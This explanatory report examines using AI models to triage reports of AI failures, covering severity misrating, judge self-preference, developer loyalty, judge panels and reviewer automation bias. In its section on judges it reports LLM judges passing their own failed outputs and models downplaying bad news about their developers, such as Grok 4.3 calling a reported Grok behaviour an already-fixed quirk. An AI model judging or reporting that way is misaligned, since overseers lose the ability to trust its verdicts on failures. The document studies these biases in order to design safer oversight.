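Claude and the firms agreed exactly on 88% of the flaws. Claude rated 169 flaws higher than the firms did and 56 lower. Of the 189 flaws that the firms called critical, Claude underrated 19, or 10%. Weighted kappa for this table is about 0.73, well below the 0.96 of the constructed model that missed 60%.

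The true miss rate could be higher than 10%. The firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws, and Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws when it reports to the software's maintainers, so a critical flaw that Claude rated low is probably less likely to have reached a firm. The table contains only 34 flaws that Claude rated low, and the firms called three of them critical. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the firms saw Claude's ratings before giving their own. Seeing those ratings could have raised the agreement.

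Agreement was much worse in a smaller group of flaws that had already become public. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) compares Claude Mythos Preview's ratings of 27 flaws with those of independent scorers and the affected maintainers. Mythos rated 13 too high and one too low, and only one of its eight critical ratings held up. For example, it rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such facts are hard to learn from source code, and a triage model may similarly lack them when a report doesn't explain how people use the reported model.

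Models also overrate flaws that other people report. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight older models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The best combination of model and prompt rated 49.6% of reports correctly, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included an example report, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as low.

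Feng and colleagues looked more closely at four reports and concluded that models tend to treat "could lead to" as if the consequence had happened, and missing information as if the worst were true. Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, made a similar mistake with a report showing that somebody could change an account's email address without a password. Opus inferred that an attacker could take over the whole account, which the reporter had not claimed, and rated the flaw 6.1 out of 10. The official US vulnerability database rates it 3.5, but Huntr rates it 8.1, so it isn't clear how wrong Opus was.

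Overrating flaws can also delay the review of serious ones. Claude rated 302 flaws as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them. If reviewers work through these 302 in random order, they may review many lesser flaws before they reach any given critical one.

### Clustering in the middle of the scale

In medicine, frontier models have made a different error by avoiding both ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had several of them score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 for an unrecognisable clock to 5 for an accurate one. There were about 100 drawings at each score. GPT-5 correctly scored 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and 22% of those that deserved a 5, usually missing by one point. Across all the drawings, 92% of its scores were within one point of the correct one, and that figure alone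 would have made it look reliable.

GPT-5 gave the top score of 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 that deserved a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet avoided the ends of the scale more than GPT-5 did. An image model trained on thousands of scored drawings did not show the same pattern.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, also did worst on the most and least urgent cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) found that the tool's advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies and was too urgent in 65% of responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home. For cases that needed a doctor within weeks, it was right 93% of the time. The emergency figure comes from only two medical scenarios, each in two versions. The tool also had to choose one of four urgency levels without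 qualifying its answer.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that human raters' essay scores bunched near their average, as models' scores did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from training on human preferences, but they did not test that explanation.

Part of the explanation may be hedging. Suppose a model assigns a report a 40% chance of being critical, 30% of being major and 30% of being moderate. "Critical" is the most likely answer, but under the squared penalties of weighted kappa its expected penalty is 1.5, compared with 0.7 for "major". A developer who tunes a triage model to minimise those penalties will therefore reward it for choosing middle ratings in uncertain cases.

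*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model judges favoured a score of 4, so the favourite rating isn't always the midpoint. This preference makes minor failures look more serious if 5 is the most severe score, or serious failures look minor if 1 is. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) audits judges by reversing the numbers on the scale, converting the answers back and checking whether they differ from the original answers more than repeated answers on the original scale differ from each other. A triage team could run the same test on a few hundred old reports.

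### Rare, delayed and widely shared harms

No published study seems to have tested whether triage models underrate AI failures that happen rarely, cause harm slowly or affect many people a little. There are reasons to expect that they do, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect.

The best evidence that models underrate seriousness concerns delayed harm. The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed were ones where the main danger was that the patient would get worse. In the asthma scenario, it identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed no emergencies in 128 responses to four textbook cases, which included stroke and anaphylaxis. This fits the idea that models judge a present state better than its likely course, but the asthma scenario alone produced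 28 of the 33 misses. A triage model might similarly underrate a failure in which a chatbot slowly encourages a user's delusions, because no single message looks alarming.

Reassuring remarks can also change a rating. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation 13% of the time when a friend or relative in the scenario played down the symptoms, and 3% of the time otherwise. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, but the effect is still a concern for reports like the one from the teacher in Culiacán, who added that she didn't know whether her student meant his threat.

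The nearest evidence on harm spread over many people comes from the MIT tracker's ratings of ten types of harm, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Differences were more common for harms that are hard to quantify. Mylius doesn't say whether those ratings were too high or too low.

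A single report also usually doesn't show how far a harm has spread. Suppose an assistant gives users the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit, and 50,000 people lose €40 each. The total loss is €2 million, but a report from one of them describes a loss of €40, which could reasonably be rated minor. Similarly, a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations looks like a fluke to the person who reports it, but a service with 20 million conversations a week would produce 200 of them weekly. A triage model can't make either calculation unless somebody gives it the usage figures.

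### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to keep the scores for likelihood and harm separate. If a model rates both from 1 to 5 and the pipeline multiplies them, a rare failure that could kill someone (1 × 5) gets the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). With separate scores, a team can send every report with a harm score of 5 to a person, however unlikely the failure seems. For harms spread across many people, the developer can use its own usage data to add the number of people exposed.

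Scoring each component separately also lets ordinary software calculate the overall score. Feng and colleagues describe two models that gave a flaw 9.8 when their own ratings of its components produced 10.0 under the CVSS formula. Current models can rate some components fairly well. In *From Description to Score* (2025), GPT-5 was right 78% of the time about how far a flaw lets an attacker alter data, against a baseline of 37%.

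It is hard to decide how much future harm to count. Feng and colleagues rewrote reports to separate the effects a reporter had demonstrated from those the reporter only claimed. This lowered Opus 5.5's rating of the email flaw from 6.1 to 4.2. But in another case, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted only the file that the demonstration had created, although the flaw might have let an attacker overwrite existing files. A rule against speculation could therefore lower the ratings of delayed harms even further. Asking for two harm scores, one for what has happened and one for what could plausibly follow, would avoid this, though the second would still depend on the model's judgement.

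Anchored examples, which show the model what a report at each level looks like, are easy to add but less dependable. When Zhang and colleagues added five example drawings for each score, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 22% to 52% on the best drawings but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. With the Huntr reports, adding one example lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four points, and some small models rated the example instead of the report. Examples may also work badly for new types of failure, which don't look like any of the critical examples.

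Lowering the threshold for escalation catches failures that the model underrates by only one level, whatever the cause, but it gives people more to read. In Anthropic's table, if people read only the flaws Claude rates critical, they read 302 of the 1,868 and find 170 of the 189 critical ones, or 90%. If they also read the flaws it rates high, they find 184, or 97%, but have to read 1,430, which is about 80 more for each extra critical flaw.

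The first option to try, because it probably takes the least work, is to have people read every report rated critical, plus those rated one level lower that have the maximum score for plausible harm. No one seems to have tested this on AI failures, and it would miss any report that the model underrates on both scales. Even reading every report rated critical or one level lower would have missed five of the 19 critical flaws that Claude underrated, because Claude rated those five medium or low.

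## Choosing a triage model that does not favour its own developer

Some triage models are made by the company whose failures they sort. The OECD's monitor uses OpenAI models to process incidents that include OpenAI's own, and a Claude model looks for duplicates among reports about Claude Code. If a model favours its own developer, the errors will be systematic.

If the health assistant in the pharmacist's report from Recife runs on the same language model that triages the report, the triage model may rate the assistant's answer as convincing because it would have written much the same words. If the assistant runs on another model from the same family, the resemblance is weaker but may still matter. Both cases are self-preference. The triage model may also play the report down because it names the company that made both the assistant and the triage model, even if the report quotes no answer.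 This is better called developer loyalty, and it needs separate treatment because removing the company's name doesn't change the answer's writing style.

### How often judges pass their own failures

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to the problem in 2024 with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had models such as GPT-4 judge summaries of news articles, and found that self-preference correlated with the ability to recognise one's own summaries. A weakness of early tests like this is that a judge may pick its own summary because that summary is better.

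Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid this by counting only mistakes. Twelve models wrote answers, and the same twelve judged all the answers against yes/no criteria. In two of the three tests, software could establish the correct verdict, for example by running a program to see whether it worked. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues measured the share of failed criteria that it wrongly marked as met. They divided the judge's share for its own answers by its average share for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

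These are some of the results for computer code:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

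GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures, and its ratio is high mainly because it passed only 2% of other models' failures. Claude Haiku passed the same share of its own, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also passed 22% of other models' failures. GPT-5's gap is still large, and it rests on 337 failures, so a small sample doesn't explain it. Only 65% of Qwen's verdicts were correct overall because it rejected a lot of working code, although it appears to be the best judge in the table.

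The spread was much narrower elsewhere. When the criteria were simple instructions, such as not using commas, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and the highest (GPT-5 again) came from only 7 wrong passes in 32 failures. On medical conversations, they ran from 0.71 to 1.54. No software can check whether medical advice is good, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 gave its own medical answers a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100 relative to other models' answers.

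Judges favoured their own answers more on some medical topics than on others. For criteria about emergency referrals, the advantage they gave their own answers, measured in odds, was about twice as large as for criteria with no particular topic. For communication it was more than six times as large, but that estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38. Pombal and colleagues also stress negative criteria, which describe something an answer should not do, but those increased the advantage by only about 8%. The result for emergencies is the most worrying for triage, because a failure report can depend on whether a chatbot should have sent a suicidal user to a crisis line.

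Judges also favoured themselves much more when choosing between two answers than when checking one answer against criteria. Triage mostly involves checking one answer at a time, so studies that use head-to-head choices probably overstate the problem for triage.

### Favouritism or a hard question

A model that gets a question wrong may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the measured self-preference this explains. They reran four earlier experiments in which judges chose between two answers, and looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. They measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's that was also worse than the competing answer, and measured again. A judge that is merely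 unsure should choose the two worse answers about equally often.

In one of their results, for example, Qwen2.5-72B got 50 questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On those questions, it voted for its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time. The difference, 19.3 percentage points, is the part of the apparent self-preference that depends on who wrote the answer. The other 42.7 points, or 69% of the total, would have occurred anyway.

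On average across the experiments, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared in this way. The study's introduction and conclusion support this reading, although its abstract can be read as saying that the results that survived the check account for 89.6% of the bias. The numbers support it too, since the plain average of the reductions in 50 of the 54 rows, all except those for news summaries, is 89.6%. In some of those rows, judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models', which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Capping those reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. Overall, judges voted for their own wrong answers 39% of the time, about 5 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers.

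The effect reversed on the news summaries, which came from the 2024 experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about half the time, and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

Self-preference persisted in several of the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's excess was 20 points on mathematics and 10 on code, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 23 points on MMLU, though it had none on mathematics. Each figure is based on 20 to 58 questions, and the models are old. But a triage team is more likely to use a large model than one of the small ones that lowered the average.

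GPT-5 was also still lenient towards its own code after a similar check, though less so. Its failures were harder to spot than most, which inflates its ratio of 20. When Pombal and colleagues counted only the tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

A wrongly closed report does the same damage whether the triage model favoured its developer or failed to recognise the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the triage model also reads "2,5 ml" as 25 ml, it will not recognise the error the pharmacist reported. A model from another developer would help only if it reads the comma as a decimal point. If every model misreads it, the team needs a person to review such reports.

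Having the judge reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in the Qwen family. Pombal and colleagues found that turning up the reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its accuracy on simple instructions from 84% to 92%, while its self-preference ratio rose from about 1 to about 1.6.

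### Newer models and model families

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and covers eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The main measure compares the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the difference.

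All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other models ranked Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, slightly below the middle of the list, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7.

Simpler measures of self-preference would have identified the wrong model. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, the highest share of any judge. But the other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so most of that preference was probably deserved. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of competitors but scored them 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than other judges did. The bias in a pipeline can therefore depend on whether the same model is used to score answers or to rank them.

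The study can't show which judges were right. A model may favour its own answers because it applies a particular standard of good medical advice, and that standard could be better than the other judges'. A blinded review by physicians is unfinished but should help settle this.

Ansari and colleagues also found that models ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than models from other families did, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolates the family effect by never showing judges their own text. The study covered four older families of openly available models in 9,312 head-to-head judgments. Answers did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with judges from their own family than with judges from other families.

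The judge from the Yi family favoured Yi's answers, giving them 49.7% of the available votes when other judges gave them 42.1%. This bias was easy to miss because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families', and the Yi judge gave them about as much support as it gave the others. Comparing how often a triage model closes reports about its own developer with how often it closes reports about others can mislead in the same way, because one developer's products may fail more seriously. A fair comparison gives the same reports to triage models from different developers.

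Familiarity seems to play a part in family preference. On average, each word or word fragment in a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge as one in an answer from another family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the statistical effect of shared family shrank by 61%. This fits the idea that models favour text resembling what they would have written, but it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

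### Going easy on the developer

A report can describe a company's failure without quoting its model's output. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) studied how models handle such material. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and from links posted on the technology forum Hacker News. They then used 25 different prompts to ask 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories. Other models graded every answer from 1 to 5 on how it treated the company in its language, content and completeness. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the experiment.

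The analysis adjusts for how bad each story is, how harsh each model is, and differences between prompts and between graders. The resulting score measures how much extra favour a company's models show when the story is about their own company. A score of 0 means no partiality, while 1 would mean that a model is always as favourable as possible to its own company and as unfavourable as possible to the rest.

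| Company | All three models | One recent model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.130 (Grok 4.3) |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.048 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.037 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.031 (GPT-5.5) |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.001 (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Meta | −0.003 | 0.017 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Google | −0.011 | 0.000 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The evidence that models favour their own developer is very strong for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is none for Alibaba, Meta and Google. In one of the most extreme examples, Grok 4.3 was given a post about Grok looking up Elon Musk's views before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, and was asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI. It recommended no change and called the behaviour a passing quirk that xAI had already fixed.

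Finke and Casper note that at each of the four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest model was the least partial. This is encouraging but not firm evidence, because Grok 4.3 was level with another Grok model and the differences at Anthropic and OpenAI are small enough to be due to chance. Newer models may also be better at detecting that they are being tested. Two Claude models sometimes wrote that the user might be testing whether they would accept a made-up story.

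Those suspicions are themselves a concern, because triage includes checking whether a report is true. A keyword search flagged possible doubts about whether the story was real in 22% of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies, though some of the hits were false. Models may also doubt a story that broke after their training data ends, but correcting for this left the overall partiality almost unchanged.

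The models that graded the answers came from the same seven companies, and they didn't favour their own developers. A Claude grader, for example, was no more lenient with answers that defended Anthropic. The graders knew which company each story was about, but not which model had written the answer. So seeing its developer's name doesn't always make a model partial, at least when it has a detailed marking scheme and is judging someone else's discussion of the news.

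Triaging a failure report is probably more like the discussion task than the grading task, because the report usually names the developer or its product and the triage model has to judge the bad news itself. Several of the 25 prompts are close to what a triage pipeline might use, such as requests for a summary, for a judgement of whether the story is accurate, and for a score from 0 to 10 for how bad the story makes the company look. But the published effects pool all 25 prompts, including requests for advice on boycotts and on changing the company's leadership, which leave much more room for opinion. A triage prompt with strict criteria might produce less partiality, but nobody seems to have tested this on failure reports.

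Even a small shift in scores could matter for reports near a cut-off. In a constructed example, a triage model scores reports from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score at least 3. Serious reports score 3.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the pipeline keeps 84% of them. OpenAI's estimate corresponds to roughly 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale, and a downward shift of that size would reduce the share kept to about 80%. xAI's corresponds to roughly 0.6 of a point and would reduce it to about 60%. These figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that the whole effect carries over to severity scores.

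Finke and Casper can't say why the effect exists. A company may have trained for it, it may be a side effect of something else in training, or a model may have developed it by itself. They point out that Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, asks the model to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be careful about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation. They suggest that developers state outright that their models should be impartial towards them. A triage team can easily add a similar sentence to its prompt, but would have to test whether it changes anything.

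### Hiding names

Removing names does little to reduce self-preference. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues used for this comparison in the medical study, the judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 places when names were hidden and 1.15 when they were shown. The bias may have been slightly smaller with names shown because seeing them led the judges to give rankings that looked fairer.

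Models can partly recognise their own text even when it isn't labelled with their name. Pombal and colleagues asked nine openly available models whether they had written each piece of code. Compared with when it judged unrelated models' code, a model was 1.88 times as likely to pass a failure when it recognised the code as its own, and 0.72 times as likely when it didn't recognise its own code. Paraphrasing a quoted answer might disguise its style, but a triage pipeline needs the reported model's exact words as evidence.

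Hiding names makes more sense against developer loyalty, which presumably depends on identifying whose product failed. Nobody seems to have repeated Finke and Casper's experiment with the names removed. Ordinary software could replace company and product names with neutral labels before the severity rating, and keep the originals for routing and finding duplicates. This won't always hide the developer, because a report may mention a well-known lawsuit or a distinctive feature, or quote a chatbot introducing itself. Names can also convey useful facts, such as whether the product is meant for children, which the labels would need to preserve.

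### Using another developer's model

A triage model from an unrelated developer avoids both self-preference and developer loyalty, but it can easily be a worse choice if it is weaker. In the test on code, Gemma 3 27B showed almost no self-preference, yet it passed 51% of unrelated models' failures, while GPT-5 passed 38% of its own. A developer that replaced GPT-5 with Gemma to triage reports about GPT-5 would remove the bias but probably miss more failures. Candidates are best compared by the share of serious reports about the developer's own products that they miss, and self-preference matters only to the extent that it affects that share.

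Between models of similar ability, the better choice is one whose developer did not make the product being reported. Finke and Casper's results support using models from Google, Meta and Alibaba even for reports about those companies' own products, as well as for other companies' products, since these models showed no loyalty to their developers. They may still show self-preference, however. Google's Gemma 2 had the largest family effect in the study by Awuni and colleagues, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked its own medical answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did.

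Choosing an unrelated triage model is also difficult, because even a startup's own model may be related to the model it is supposed to check. Companies train models partly on text from other companies' models, and Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree as a result. They cite earlier research in which judge models favoured models trained on text that the judges had generated.

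Developers may also object to sending a competitor detailed reports of unfixed flaws. They can avoid this by running an openly available model on their own computers, though it would be less capable. A public incident database has less need for secrecy, but it receives reports about every developer, so any single model would have to triage some reports about its own developer. The database's operators could instead give each report to a model from a company not involved in the report. Different models may score severity differently, so the operators would have to test them on the same reports before comparing their scores.

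### Mixed panels

A database can avoid relying on one developer's model by using a panel of judges from several developers. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to risks to children, uses Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade answers. All three judges follow the same instructions, including one to ignore excuses such as a fictional setting if the answer would still help someone harm a child. GPT-5.4 is also one of the models the panel grades.

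Panels of judges reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's code was 4.2, compared with 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet's code, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On simple instructions, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from mixing families. Pombal and colleagues attribute it mainly to the quality of the judges and, to a lesser extent, to the number of families. But their analysis predicts the average self-preference of the individual members, not that of the panel's vote. In that analysis, better judges and more families are both associated with slightly more self-preference, so it doesn't show that adding families makes a panel fairer.

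A panel of judges can miss fewer harmful answers if it leaves out any judge related to the reported model. Suppose three judges vote on whether a reported answer is harmful. Two are unrelated to the reported model and each miss 10% of harmful answers, while the third is the reported model itself and misses 40%. If their errors are independent, the majority misses 8.2% of harmful answers. Replacing the reported model with another unrelated judge that misses 10% lowers this to 2.8%. Using only the two unrelated judges, and keeping a report if either finds harm, would lower it to 1%, but people would have to review more false alarms.

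Real judges' errors are not independent, so these figures are too optimistic. Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that all twelve models had failed, where the only correct verdict was "fail". If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, their verdicts would have agreed no more than expected by chance. But judges from different companies wrongly passed some of the same answers, and their agreement was above chance, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On simple instructions, it was 0.31.

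Shared errors limit how accurate a panel of judges can be. If every judge misses the same 5% of harmful answers, the panel will miss at least 5%, however many members it has.

The make-up of a panel can change many of its verdicts. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, panels with one judge related to one of the two candidates chose a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some differences have causes other than family preference. A panel of only Gemma judges differed in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma tended to pick whichever answer came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, Gemma changed its choice in 79% of pairs. A triage model that compares two reports or ranks a batch of them could have the same problem, so the pipeline should run such comparisons in both orders.

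Panels also cost more. Elastic's system costs about $2 per report, so having a second model repeat the work would add about another $2. It is cheaper to use one strong model for most of the pipeline and add an unrelated model only for reports about the first model's developer, at the steps that assess whether the failure is real and how serious it is. If the two verdicts differ, a person should read the original report before seeing either one.

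## Keeping reviewers from deferring to the first verdict

Reviewers often see the triage model's verdict before the report, and some never open the report. The damage this does depends on how much authority the model has and how readily people, or other models, accept its verdict.

### Three degrees of authority

A triage model can rank the queue, recommend a verdict or close reports by itself.

Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* explains that HackerOne's Smart Routing sends each report to an analyst based on the analyst's skills, the report's severity and the reporter's record. People still make every decision, but a system that favours reporters with a good record will put a first-time reporter, such as a pharmacist in Recife, behind the regulars. If the queue never empties, reports at the bottom may never be reviewed.

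Elastic's system recommends a verdict, and a person decides. HackenProof, a bug bounty platform used by cryptocurrency projects, has a similar tool. Its *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes how the tool lets an assistant such as Claude read a report, check it against the programme's rules, look for duplicates and draft a decision. Bugcrowd says a member of its triage team reviews every automated submission by hand.

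HackenProof now also uses AI to triage 70% of its submissions with no human involved, and it aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026), which cites a HackenProof blog post. CoinLab gives no error rate and doesn't say how many of these submissions the AI rejected, though a platform that receives a lot of junk has presumably automated many rejections.

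HackerOne has begun to close clear-cut cases such as duplicates and spam automatically, according to the same article. Under its published policy, *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026), AI agents can't by default take sensitive actions without human oversight. The policy's examples include paying bounties and changing a programme's scope, but not closing a report. It is most explicit about the mistakes that are easiest to notice, since a wrong payment shows up in somebody's accounts but a wrong closure may never come to light.

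A model's authority can also grow gradually. At Splunk, Nitu at first had a system only propose verdicts. After the test runs, Nitu let it post verdicts to the internal ticket by itself whenever its evidence rules were satisfied. People can still change a verdict, but one that used to need a reviewer's approval now stands unless someone objects.

### When a person makes the final decision

Elastic argues that because a person reviews every report before the company acts on it, "accuracy affects efficiency, not safety". This would be true if reviewers were equally likely to recognise a serious report whatever the model recommended.

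In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 50 are serious, and reviewers working alone would miss 10% of those, or five. If reviewers see a model's recommendation first, they miss only 5% of the serious reports it correctly recommends keeping, but 40% of those it wrongly recommends closing.

- If the model is wrong about 10 of the 50, reviewers miss four of those ten and two of the other forty. That makes six, which is worse than having no model.
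- If it is wrong about only five, reviewers miss two of those and about two of the rest. That makes four, which is better than having no model.

The model's accuracy can determine whether using it is safer or more dangerous than having people work alone, even though a person makes every final decision.

Elastic's reviewers may not judge independently, going by the company's own description. They get the model's analysis as an internal comment on the report, and Elastic says they can confirm or override the verdict from that comment alone. The aim is to let an engineer decide in minutes instead of the usual half an hour to an hour. Much of the time saved would have gone to reading and checking the report. The reviewers also never judge the reports that HackerOne's AI has already screened out.

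### Why people follow a wrong verdict

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely because it is usually right. Automation bias means following its verdict despite contrary evidence, or missing what it didn't flag. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained both as problems of attention. People have limited attention, and they direct it elsewhere when an automated system seems reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's work and notes that people therefore skip their own checks most often when they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

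Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the triage model recommends closing the pharmacist's report as a duplicate of the outdated drug table, and the reviewer agrees even though the letter clearly describes a misread comma. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a reviewer never opens the report because the model rated it low.

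Most of the recent evidence on how people respond to wrong advice from language models comes from studies of doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored about 73% across all six cases, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the difference on them was about 24 percentage points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

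Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested having doctors answer questions before seeing a language model's answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the model's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

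In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them (35%). What they thought of the sources made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the model's sources | Cases | Correct answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the wrong answer | 23 | 15 (65%) |
| None supports it | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing sources at random, and a physician who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources generously. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that showing evidence beside each verdict, as Nitu's system does, prevents automation bias. A rejection that cites the product's documentation may persuade a reviewer even when the documentation is inconclusive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations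 made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Some trials have found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from an image model, and 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. That is 0.2% of all the assessments, but 10% of the 120 in which the model's displayed prediction was wrong. The 10% is still well below the 35% among the dermatologists, though the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 120 may include cases that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway.

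No comparable trial seems to exist for people who review failure reports. They may defer to the model less than doctors do, because they know that it often errs and that the queue is full of junk, or they may defer more, because they have less at stake in any one case.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Sorting failure reports isn't a listed use, so the article will probably not bind most triage teams. Awareness alone is also weak protection, since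 wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had plenty of training.

### The rare-target effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

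The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a hospital, where very few images show cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases had cancer.

A triage model creates these conditions by sorting the queue. In the example from the first section, the pipeline kept 100 reports, of which 40 were serious, and closed 900, of which 10 were serious. A reviewer who checks the closed reports will find only about one serious report in every 90.

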